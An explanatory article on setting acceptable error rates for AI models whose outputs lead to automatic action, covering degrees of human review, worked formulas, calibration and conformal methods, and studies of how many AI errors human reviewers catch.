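# How accurate an AI model must be when its outputs lead to automatic action

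## What does it mean for a model's output to be closely tied to action?

Organisations use the scores, labels, forecasts and drafted text that AI models produce to decide whom to pay, whom to investigate, what to prescribe and which files to delete. Every model gets some outputs wrong, and how much harm a wrong output does depends on what happens after it. Coupling means how directly an output leads to an action. It depends on who or what stands between the two, how much time there is to intervene, and whether anyone can undo the action.

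Suppose a bank's model scores every account for the likelihood of fraud, and in one month 1,000 accounts score above the bank's threshold. Honest customers own 300 of them. If an investigator spends twenty minutes reviewing each account, the bank wastes 100 hours on the model's mistakes, and the 300 customers never hear about it. If the bank instead freezes every account above the threshold automatically, the model is just as accurate, but 300 honest customers cannot use their accounts to pay their rent.

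Commercial products often combine both uses on one scale. Radar, the fraud-detection service of the payments company Stripe, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar by default blocks payments that score 75 or more and allows those that score 65 to 74, which merchants on some plans can then inspect in a manual review queue. The merchant loses the sale if a legitimate payment scores 80, but if it scores 70, the payment goes through and takes a few minutes to check if someone reviews it.

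Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has run something close to the bank experiment, though with a simple data match instead of an AI model. HMRC pays Child Benefit, which families lose if they move abroad, and it compared its list of claimants with airline travel records. Between August and October 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries based on matches. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), it suspended payment at once in these cases and asked for proof of residence afterwards. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 cases closed by late July involved eligible families. Since March 2026 claimants have had a month to reply before any suspension. HMRC also improved its selection of cases, but slightly more than half of the first 650 or so closed under the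 new procedure still involved eligible families. These families now mainly have to fill in a form, whereas under the old procedure their payments would have stopped first.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an output that wrongly reports the thing a model is looking for, such as a fraud flag on an honest customer. A false negative is an output that misses it, such as a low score that lets a fraudulent payment through. Either can be the worse mistake. A missed tumour usually matters more than an unnecessary second scan, but a wrongful arrest may matter more than a missed shoplifter. An error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong for the use in question. Where one kind of error does more harm than the other, each needs its own error rate, with an acceptable level based on the harm it does.

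An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. HMRC's 14,400 false positives were about 61% of the closed cases, but only about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is more useful for judging the suspension because it gives the chance that a family whose money has just stopped was entitled to it.

Adding a delay or a human review between a model's output and the resulting action reduces the harm from false positives, but it can also make correct flags less useful. If eligible families get a month's grace before their payments stop, families who have left the country are also paid for another month. The effect is stronger in bank fraud, since a thief can empty an account while the investigator is still reading the file. Avoiding these losses is a legitimate reason to act automatically, because human review can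 lead to them even when the reviewer does the job well.

### Five degrees of coupling

Who or what stands between output and effect varies a good deal, but five arrangements cover most cases.

| Degree | What must happen before the output takes effect | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | A person decides what to do, with the output as one fact among others | A shop manager reads a sales forecast before ordering stock |
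| Recommendation with prior review | A person approves the specific action | A phone drafts a reply, and its owner taps to send it |
| Action unless a person objects in time | A countdown runs out | A watch detects a hard fall and calls an ambulance unless the wearer cancels |
| Action with retrospective review | Nothing; a person looks afterwards, at every case or at a sample | A spam filter moves a message to a folder that the owner sometimes checks |
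| Action with no review | Nothing, and nobody looks afterwards | A mail server discards a message, and neither sender nor recipient finds out |

The largest step is from requiring a reviewer's approval to letting the reviewer object before a countdown ends, because the action then goes ahead if the reviewer doesn't respond. A reviewer who is ill or busy no longer delays the action.

Published scales for ships put the break in the same place. A British industry code, reproduced in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), has a "directed" level at which the vessel acts only on an operator's command or permission. At the "delegated" level, the vessel announces what it is about to do and acts unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. At higher levels, a "monitored" vessel acts and reports, and an "autonomous" one need not notify anyone. The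 code adds that the level can differ between functions aboard the same vessel. The same is true of software. Radar acts by itself at a score of 80 but at most requests a review at 70. How closely a model is tied to action can therefore depend on which of its outputs is being considered.

Retrospective review is the easiest arrangement to overrate. A merchant who discovers that Stripe Radar has blocked a good customer can add that customer to an allow list. Stripe explains that this prevents future blocks but does not retry the payment, so the merchant may still lose the original sale.

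All five degrees describe procedures, which people do not always follow as intended. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. An investigator who sees a score of 92 before opening the file may read the file looking for confirmation, and so approve a false positive. The same investigator may never open a file that scored 12, and so miss a false negative. When the bias is strong enough, prior review becomes nominal review, in which the approval step still exists but stops few or no errors, and the system in practice acts alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) lists preventing users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem for systems that ask for approval only at consequential moments. A signature does not necessarily meet the legal tests for whether a human took part in a decision.

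### Time, reversibility, volume and clustering

Two systems with the same reviewer in the same position can still do very different amounts of harm, partly because of how long people have to stop a mistake and how long it takes to reverse one. A veto window helps only if a person has time to notice the problem, understand it and respond. Ten seconds may be enough to cancel a mistaken ambulance call but not to check a loan file. An example of slow reversal comes from Thailand, where in September 2025 banks were freezing accounts they suspected of passing on scammers' money, including some that belonged to innocent people. Small retailers could not trade and complained of little or no warning or right of redress, as Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts* reported. The banks then agreed to release innocent customers' accounts within four hours to one working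 day, down from three to seven days, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). They also agreed to hold only the sum linked to the suspected fraud and leave the rest of the account usable. Both changes reduce the harm from a mistaken freeze without making the banks' suspicions more accurate.

Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, how fast, and with how much effort or money. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) point out that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorised it. They write about agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. They separate records that are easy to undo, such as a pending case note that a caseworker can amend, from committed ones, such as a payment or a final filing, which take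 a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. A manager's approval does not make a wire transfer easier to recall, and an agent that writes only drafts may need no approval until somebody submits them. Designers can therefore tie outputs less closely to action without adding a reviewer, by having the software write to a pending record first.

Actions that an organisation can reverse in principle are often slow to reverse in practice. Lifting a freeze on a bank account is presumably simple. Yet *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026), an article in *American Banker*, describes Kyle Horn, a San Diego precious-metals dealer who says that Bank of America closed his business account with about $50,000 inside and that he was still trying to recover the money eighteen months later. The effect on Horn is much the same whether software or an employee made the original decision. HMRC backdated the payments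 of every family it confirmed as eligible, which restored all the money but could not undo the weeks they had gone without it. On Marks's figures, roughly 1,600 of the eligible families were not confirmed until after the end of December, though some may have had their payments back before then.

The volume of decisions matters because a 1% error rate means one mistake in a hundred decisions but ten thousand in a million. Volume also determines how many errors pile up before anyone notices a problem. HMRC staff suspended 3,656 claims in a pilot over ten months of 2024. The full rollout reached 23,794 enquiries in about three months, and complaints became loud only in October, after most of the letters had gone out. When HMRC restarted in 2026, it limited itself to 50 new cases a week at first, the National Audit Office found. Such a cap doesn't improve accuracy, but it is one of the cheaper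 protections available because it limits how many cases an undiscovered fault can affect.

The last factor is whether errors occur one at a time or in clusters. Different employees tend to make different mistakes, but a model or a matching rule repeats the same mistake on every case that shares the feature it handles badly. An average error rate hides these clusters. For example, some people in Northern Ireland flew abroad and came home through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border, so the travel data showed their departure but not their return. Of the 826 Northern Irish claimants who received an enquiry, 744 (90%) were eligible, compared with 61% overall.

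Clustering also overwhelms whatever is supposed to absorb the errors. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a request for confirmation before crossing. When a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dead signals in one day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. The requests were not errors, and they would have been routine if they had arrived one at a time. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

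In Thailand, the freezes also harmed people whose accounts were not frozen. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's unusually heavy cash withdrawals to fear of the freezes. Many merchants also began taking more of their payments in cash. A few wrongful freezes spread over a year would probably not have had these effects.

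### Where the idea comes from

The five degrees derive from research on human operators and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Such a scale runs from the human doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the human.

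Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the refinement that matters most for AI models in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. To give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, they divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different extent. With the bank's fraud score, the analysis is fully automatic whether an investigator reads the score or the score triggers a freeze. The two uses differ only in how far the last two stages are automated. They also observed that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing them, which is the source of the worry about nominal review.

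According to an STS Roundtable account, Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A single scale of levels also assumes, according to the same account, that more automation must always mean less human control. This objection is fair, and it is a reason to treat time and reversibility as separate questions instead of inferring them from the degree of automation. Current schemes for agents still use such scales. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

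The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling central to the study of industrial accidents in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled system as one in which processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Failures therefore spread before anyone can isolate them.

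Perrow's theory has a second condition, complexity, which means that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand its failures even when they can't stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can retract a mistaken decision and someone can stand in for an absent teacher. Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled, and four failures coincided there that the operators could easily have handled one at a time. Perrow argued that a serious accident in such a system is rare but eventually inevitable, however hard people try to prevent it.

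Perrow uses "coupling" to describe how the parts of a whole system affect one another. Coupling between a model's output and an action is narrower, describing only the link from one output to what follows from it. It doesn't require a complex system or a chain of failures. If one wrong score freezes one account, Perrow would call that an ordinary component failure, which careful people can prevent, and the damage doesn't spread. Both kinds of coupling involve time and slack, and both depend partly on design. Perrow's example is air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible.

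## How can an acceptable error rate be calculated?

An organisation can work out how accurate a model needs to be by deciding how much harm it will accept and calculating backwards. Suppose a model produces N outputs a year, and a share e of them are wrong. Reviewers and automatic checks stop a share k of these errors before they take effect, which is the catch rate. Of the errors that get through, the organisation undoes a share r before they cause serious loss. The number of harmful errors per year, H, is then:

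H = N × e × (1 − k) × (1 − r)

Rearranging gives the highest error rate that keeps harmful errors within a chosen limit:

e = H ÷ (N × (1 − k) × (1 − r))

A company whose model makes a million decisions a year might decide to tolerate at most 100 harmful errors. The accuracy it needs then depends on its safeguards:

| Safeguards | Catch rate (k) | Share reversed (r) | Highest acceptable error rate |
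|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Weak review | 13.6% | 0 | about 0.012% |
| Strong review | 90% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Strong review and reversal | 90% | 90% | 1% |

An error rate of one in a hundred decisions is acceptable with both strong safeguards in place, but a hundred times too high with neither. Weak review barely lowers the accuracy the model needs. If review catches 13.6% of errors, a figure from research on AI agents, about 86 of every 100 still get through.

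The formula is easy to misuse by measuring r on all errors instead of the ones reviewers miss. Reviewers tend to spot blatant mistakes, such as a payment with two extra zeros, which the customer would have reported anyway. The errors they miss may go unnoticed for months. If the company can reverse 90% of all errors but only half of those its reviewers miss, the acceptable error rate in the bottom row falls from 1% to 0.2%.

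It is also a mistake to use the same catch rate, k, for false positives and false negatives. If a bank's investigator opens only high-scoring accounts, k is zero for false negatives, however careful the investigator is, so the bank should calculate the acceptable error rate separately for each kind of error.

The error rate of HMRC's Child Benefit check was far above such a limit. HMRC suspended payments before asking the families anything, so k was close to zero. To suspend no more than 100 eligible families, it would have needed to cut the match's error rate from 61% to about 0.4%.

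Working backwards like this is also useful before a model exists. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) derives the minimum performance needed to meet a business's objectives and uses it to estimate how difficult the project will be.

### When is one output worth reviewing?

The formula treats all outputs alike, but an organisation can review some and let others through. Let p be the probability that a particular output is wrong, L the loss if the error takes effect, and c the cost of a review. Review prevents an expected loss of p × k × L, so it is worth paying for when:

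p > c ÷ (k × L)

If a review costs $5, an error costs $10,000 and reviewers catch half of all errors, an output is worth reviewing when its chance of error is at least 0.1%. If an error costs only $50, this threshold rises to 20%. Worse reviewers also raise the threshold. If they catch only 13.6% of errors and an error costs $10,000, it is about 0.37%. Fewer outputs are then worth reviewing, but they are just as dangerous as before, so the company needs better reviewers or a different safeguard.

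With the same figures, reviewing a million outputs costs $5 million. The review prevents about $50 million of losses if the model is wrong 1% of the time, but only $500,000 if it is wrong 0.01% of the time.

The cheapest arrangement, which the threshold identifies, may still do more harm than the organisation has said it will accept. At an error rate of 0.1%, the cost of reviewing everything equals the losses that review prevents, but 500 errors still get through, five times the limit of 100. To stay within its limit, the organisation has to spend more than the cheapest arrangement would cost.

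Reviewers also overturn some correct outputs. If they overturn 1% of correct outputs and each such mistake costs $200, this adds about $2 to the average cost of a review and raises the acceptable error rate from 0.1% to about 0.14%.

The outputs most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to review, because checking an error that no reviewer could recognise is a poor use of time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether intervention can help, how much is at stake and what the review costs. On one measure in its benchmark, with enough capacity to review 20% of answers, ranking by all four factors did about as well as ranking by risk alone. It did better on another measure, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

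### Chow's and Elkan's rules

The review threshold is a version of an older rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to answer, and showed how its error rate depends on how often it declines. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two labels. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the system should answer only when it is more than 1 − c sure. With c at 0.2, it answers whenever it is more than 80% sure, whether 88% or 96%, and declines otherwise.

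Chow's rule is the review threshold with L and k both set to 1. It therefore assumes that declining a case leads to a known loss and no further loss after that. This is reasonable if whoever takes over the case always gets it right, but if a human reviewer misses half the errors, half of the expected loss remains.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, dealt with the choice between two actions, such as approving or refusing a payment. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if it means acting on the less likely possibility. If correct decisions cost nothing, a bank should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds:

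cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Training a classifier purely for accuracy amounts to setting this threshold at 50%, which is right only if both mistakes cost the same.

In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. On these figures the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Most of the $1,000 payments it refuses near the 4% threshold will be legitimate.

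Elkan also warned that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one and 0 for a correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether the applicant was good or bad. These figures count lost profit as a cost when the bank refuses a good customer, but don't count the profit as a gain when it lends to one. Anyone estimating L can make the same mistake, for example by counting every sale a fraud model blocks as a loss without counting the sales it allows as gains.

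### How far can the model's confidence be trusted?

Both rules need calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the outputs to which it gives a 10% chance of being wrong, about 10% are wrong. Chow assumed complete knowledge of these probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that people usually lack this knowledge in real problems, and cites work showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are far off.

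Current language models can be far off when they estimate their own chance of success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a model 87 open research problems in mathematics. It put its chance of success at 62% on average and solved about 10%. Its estimates were still somewhat informative. In about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, it had given the solved problem the higher probability.

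Elkan had noticed a similar pattern in naive Bayes classifiers, a simple older type of model. Their probabilities were too extreme, but they usually ranked cases in the right order. The remedy of finding a working threshold by experiment still applies. An organisation can group past outputs by the model's score, measure how many in each group were wrong, and use those rates instead of the stated ones.

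This only works if the ranking is informative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging a writer's age from text. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. For three of the models, sending low-confidence answers to a person would have meant reviewing the answers more likely to be right. The task was narrow, and the same models' confidence scores may still be useful elsewhere, but the result is a good reason to check them on the task at hand.

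Confident errors also limit the catch rate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected 167 wrong answers from six laboratories' models and found that 120 had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. A company that reviewed only answers below 80 would have caught at most 28% of these errors. Under a provisional rescoring, the share of errors at 80 or above fell to about half, so about half the errors would still have gone unreviewed.

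*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, so choosing a model by accuracy alone may not give the most reliable confidence estimates.

### Automating only the easier cases

In selective prediction, a model decides only the cases where it is likely to be right. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes flagging the rest for people. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two ways to balance them. An organisation can fix the highest error rate it will accept and automate as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases it wants to automate and minimise the error rate. The second approach suits a company with a fixed number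 of reviewers, but does not guarantee that the resulting error rate is acceptable.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed that the first approach could work for image recognition. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the test cases. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses.

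*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested a system that classifies clinical notes, then accepts or defers each prediction. It accepted 72.3% of predictions, and 84.4% of those were correct, compared with 71.5% when it accepted everything. The deferred cases contained about 861 errors, roughly 60% of the total. If clinicians corrected 70% of those errors, a rate the study uses as an illustration and did not measure, they would fix about 603.

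Even on that assumption, the whole system catches only 42% of errors, because k is the share of errors sent to a reviewer (60%) multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer corrects (70%). An organisation that tests its reviewers on deferred cases and uses 70% for k leaves out the errors that reviewers never see. *READY or Not* (2026) avoids this by evaluating whether the model and its reviewers, as one system, are reliable enough.

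Organisations can also choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a calibration set of cases with known answers to measure the error rate among accepted answers at each possible cut-off. It then adds a margin for chance and picks the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target. The method works with any uncertainty score, so it doesn't need calibrated confidence. If the score is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the model decides fewer cases.

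Conformal risk control is a more general method of the same kind. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) starts with a setting that an organisation can tighten, such as how readily it sends outputs to review, and a loss that never rises as the setting gets stricter. Suppose the loss is 1 when a wrong output goes ahead without review and 0 otherwise. With n calibration cases and a target α, the method picks the loosest setting at which:

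(errors that went ahead + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, at most nine errors can be allowed to lead to automatic action. For the 0.01% target in the earlier example, the company would need at least 9,999 calibration cases with no such errors.

The share of all outputs that are wrong and go ahead can only fall as review becomes stricter, but the error rate among accepted outputs can rise. If 2 of 100 accepted outputs are wrong and a stricter cut-off removes 20 correct ones, the rate goes from 2% to 2.5%. The original theorem doesn't cover losses that can rise with stricter review. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to methods whose chosen setting barely changes when one case is added to the data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows the risk to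 exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set grows.

The theorem also holds only if the strictest setting, in which people review every case, meets the target. If reviewers miss errors, it may not, and then no cut-off will. The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so the error rate for a particular group of customers could still be above the target.

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Technically, the old cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new type of fraud violates this condition. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that don't meet the condition, but an organisation still has to notice that its data have changed.

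A model's probabilities can be far too high when positives are rarer in use than in its training data. Elkan derived a correction for cases in which only the proportion of positives changes. Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on a sample that is half fraudulent, and the model gives a payment a 90% chance of fraud, which is correct for that sample. If only 1% of real payments are fraudulent, the true probability for that payment is about 8%. If the bank froze accounts based on that uncorrected score, most of them would belong to honest customers.

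### Layers of protection

Chemical plants and fuel depots have long used similar arithmetic for physical accidents. Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard fails. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of a British industry and regulator group, gives the example of a weekly task in which workers make a particular error 1% of the time, or 0.52 times a year. If an alarm and the operator's response to it fail one time in ten, the frequency falls to 0.052 a year. Adding an automatic shut-off that fails one time in a hundred lowers it to about once in 1,900 years. In the formula for models, N × e is the frequency of the original error, and (1 − k) and (1 − r) are the failure probabilities of two safeguards.

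Plant engineers limit how much they rely on an operator to respond correctly to an alarm. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), credits an ordinary alarm with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims more must treat the alarm and operator as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a much stricter standard. HSE's *Control systems* estimates that an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, some practitioners give operators no credit at all, while others claim a factor of more than ten.

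The factor of ten also comes with conditions. Bridges and Clark (2011) explain in *LOPA and Human Reliability* that the norm applies if the operator has at least 20 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and finish responding, although some companies accept five or ten minutes in a control room. They argue that a written procedure and a training programme are not enough to justify the figure, and prefer evidence from testing. For a plant with 20 operators and 130 different alarm responses, testing every operator on every response once a year takes 2,600 tests and about 430 staff-hours, or 1% of working time. Few organisations that have people review a model's outputs know how their reviewers would perform on a comparable test.

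Multiplying the layers' failure rates is only valid if the layers fail independently. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a tank gauge stuck in December 2005 while the tank was filling. The operators' display and the high-level alarm both depended on that gauge, so one fault disabled both, and the overflowing fuel exploded. People can share faults too. Bridges and Clark assume that if one member of a workgroup makes a mistake, nobody else in the group, including the supervisor, counts as protection against it, because colleagues come to trust one another.

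A reviewer who sees the model's score before opening the file is not a fully independent check, and neither is a second model trained on the same data as the first. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors let 1% through. If the second check misses half of what the first one missed, 5% get through, and the company has five times as many harmful errors as it calculated by assuming the checks were independent.

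In practice, analysts often use a convenient number without evidence for it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel-storage companies had submitted to HSE after Buncefield. The companies usually gave operators a failure probability of 0.1, which they took from a standard without supporting evidence. Many did not show that their layers of protection were independent, and some counted the same safeguard twice. Analysts could easily make a similar unsupported assumption that people who review AI outputs catch 90% of errors.

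### Objections to the calculation

Nobody knows exactly what an error costs. The loss from a wrongly frozen account might be $1,000 or $100,000, depending on whether the customer misses a rent payment or loses a business. If a review costs $5 and catches 50% of errors, the error rate above which review is worthwhile is 1% for the smaller loss and 0.01% for the larger. This uncertainty may not change the decision. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, review is worthwhile at either loss. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer depends on the loss, and the company needs a better estimate of it. Only one of the 15 analyses that Chambers and colleagues examined included a sensitivity test of this kind, and it varied a single input.

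Averages can also hide a group that suffers far more than its share of the errors, like HMRC's claimants in Northern Ireland. If a model makes one decision about each of a million people, and all 100 errors fall on a group of 10,000, the error rate for that group is 1%, a hundred times the average. An organisation can apply the formula to each group separately, with its own limit, but it must know which groups to look at, and small groups provide little data.

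Rare disasters need separate treatment. If 99 errors cost $100 each and one costs $10 million, the average is about $100,000, which is far from the cost of any of them. A very large company may need only the average, but the $10 million error could bankrupt a small one. Layer-of-protection analysis handles this by examining each accident scenario separately, and the same approach works for models. A hospital might accept 100 unnecessary repeat tests a year but set a far lower limit for fatal doses.

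The formula is weakest when a single fault causes many errors. Suppose a model normally makes no harmful errors, but each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update causes 10,000 of them. The expected number is 100 a year, which meets the limit, but in any given year the company will have either none or 10,000. It is more useful here to calculate how many errors would occur before somebody stops the system. At a million decisions a year, a fault that affects 10% of cases causes about 270 errors in a day and 8,200 in a month. Faster detection and a cap on volume, like HMRC's, both reduce that number. Agents add a further difficulty because their errors can build on one another over many steps.

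Arithmetic can't determine who should decide whether 100 harmful errors are acceptable. The company saves money by automating, while other people bear the errors and might choose a different number. Established industries have not settled this either. Most of the analyses Chambers and colleagues examined used a risk target of one in a million per year, but in several it was unclear what the risk was of, or who faced it. Requiring the calculation can still make an organisation write the number down, so that regulators, customers and courts have something specific to dispute.

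A common way to set an acceptable error rate is to compare the model with the people who do the work now. If staff cause 300 harmful errors in a million decisions, a system that causes 100 is an improvement, and requiring zero would keep the worse system in place. But the comparison has to cover the whole process, including how mistakes are caught and corrected. Suppose clerks get 0.5% of decisions wrong, a supervisor catches 80% of the mistakes, and the company reverses 90% of the rest. A million decisions then lead to 100 harmful errors. A model that makes half as many mistakes as the clerks but also replaces the supervisor would lead to 250, if the company still reverses 90% of the mistakes.

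The comparison also needs good data on how well people perform, which is often missing. ConfidenceBench found that two models judged their own confidence better than a human did, but it compared them with only one human tester. Even if the totals are equal, a model may make nearly all of its mistakes on one type of customer, and those customers were better off with the clerks.

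## How many model errors do human reviewers catch?

In published studies, reviewers have caught anything from about a fifth of a model's errors to nearly nine in ten. The rate depends on who is checking, what kind of error it is, and whether the reviewer has anything to compare the output with. People who plan a system often have no measurement, so they assume a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-assisted checks on American food benefits, assumes in its central case that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When reviewers look only at flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if reviewers correct every real error among them, and 17 do if reviewers correct 60%. The simulated AI flags 80% of the detectable errors, so in the central case the two steps together stop 64% of them.

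### Doctors checking AI advice

One of the most direct measurements comes from Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*). Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians caught about a third of these, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

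The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics. So in roughly another quarter of cases, a physician edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would overestimate how many errors its physicians catch.

Training doesn't reliably stop reviewers from missing model errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with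 90.5% in the group that received error-free recommendations.

The gap probably understates how much a wrong recommendation harms someone who reads it, because the averages include the three cases with sound advice and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

AI can improve results overall even when people follow some of its mistakes. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to diagnose tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, from MRI scans of 200 ligaments. In this randomised crossover study, the same clinicians worked both with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, but the researchers linked 45.5% of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Per 1,000 diagnoses, that is 128 mistakes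 without AI and 36 with it, of which about 16 were linked to automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' own mistakes, not the share of AI errors they accepted. It would rise if the AI helped them avoid more mistakes of other kinds, even if they followed no more bad advice than before. The figure is consistent with a high or low catch rate.

Wang and colleagues also found that the clinicians' accuracy came to vary much less, with its standard deviation falling from 13.1 percentage points to 1.9. Much of this is good, since the weaker clinicians presumably caught up, but a second opinion is less useful if it comes from a colleague who uses the same AI.

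Doctors deferred to machines long before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. About 10% led to unnecessary drugs. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

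| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a working system misleads them. Later trials with language models found the same kind of harm, though usually a smaller drop in accuracy. Unlike this experiment, they averaged results across good and bad advice.

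### Officials, bankers and journalists

A reviewer who sees one case at a time may be unable to notice some errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI was programmed for fairness (EU Policy Lab, 2025). This is not very surprising, since a single rejection may look reasonable and discrimination only shows up across many applicants. A fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected their decisions.

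Human reviewers can let obvious errors through too. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes journalists who used AI to turn articles into video scripts. Some of them, including professionals, filmed scripts containing phrases the AI had made up. The study suggests that they treated the AI as the expert, even though they were the experts on the subject and the language.

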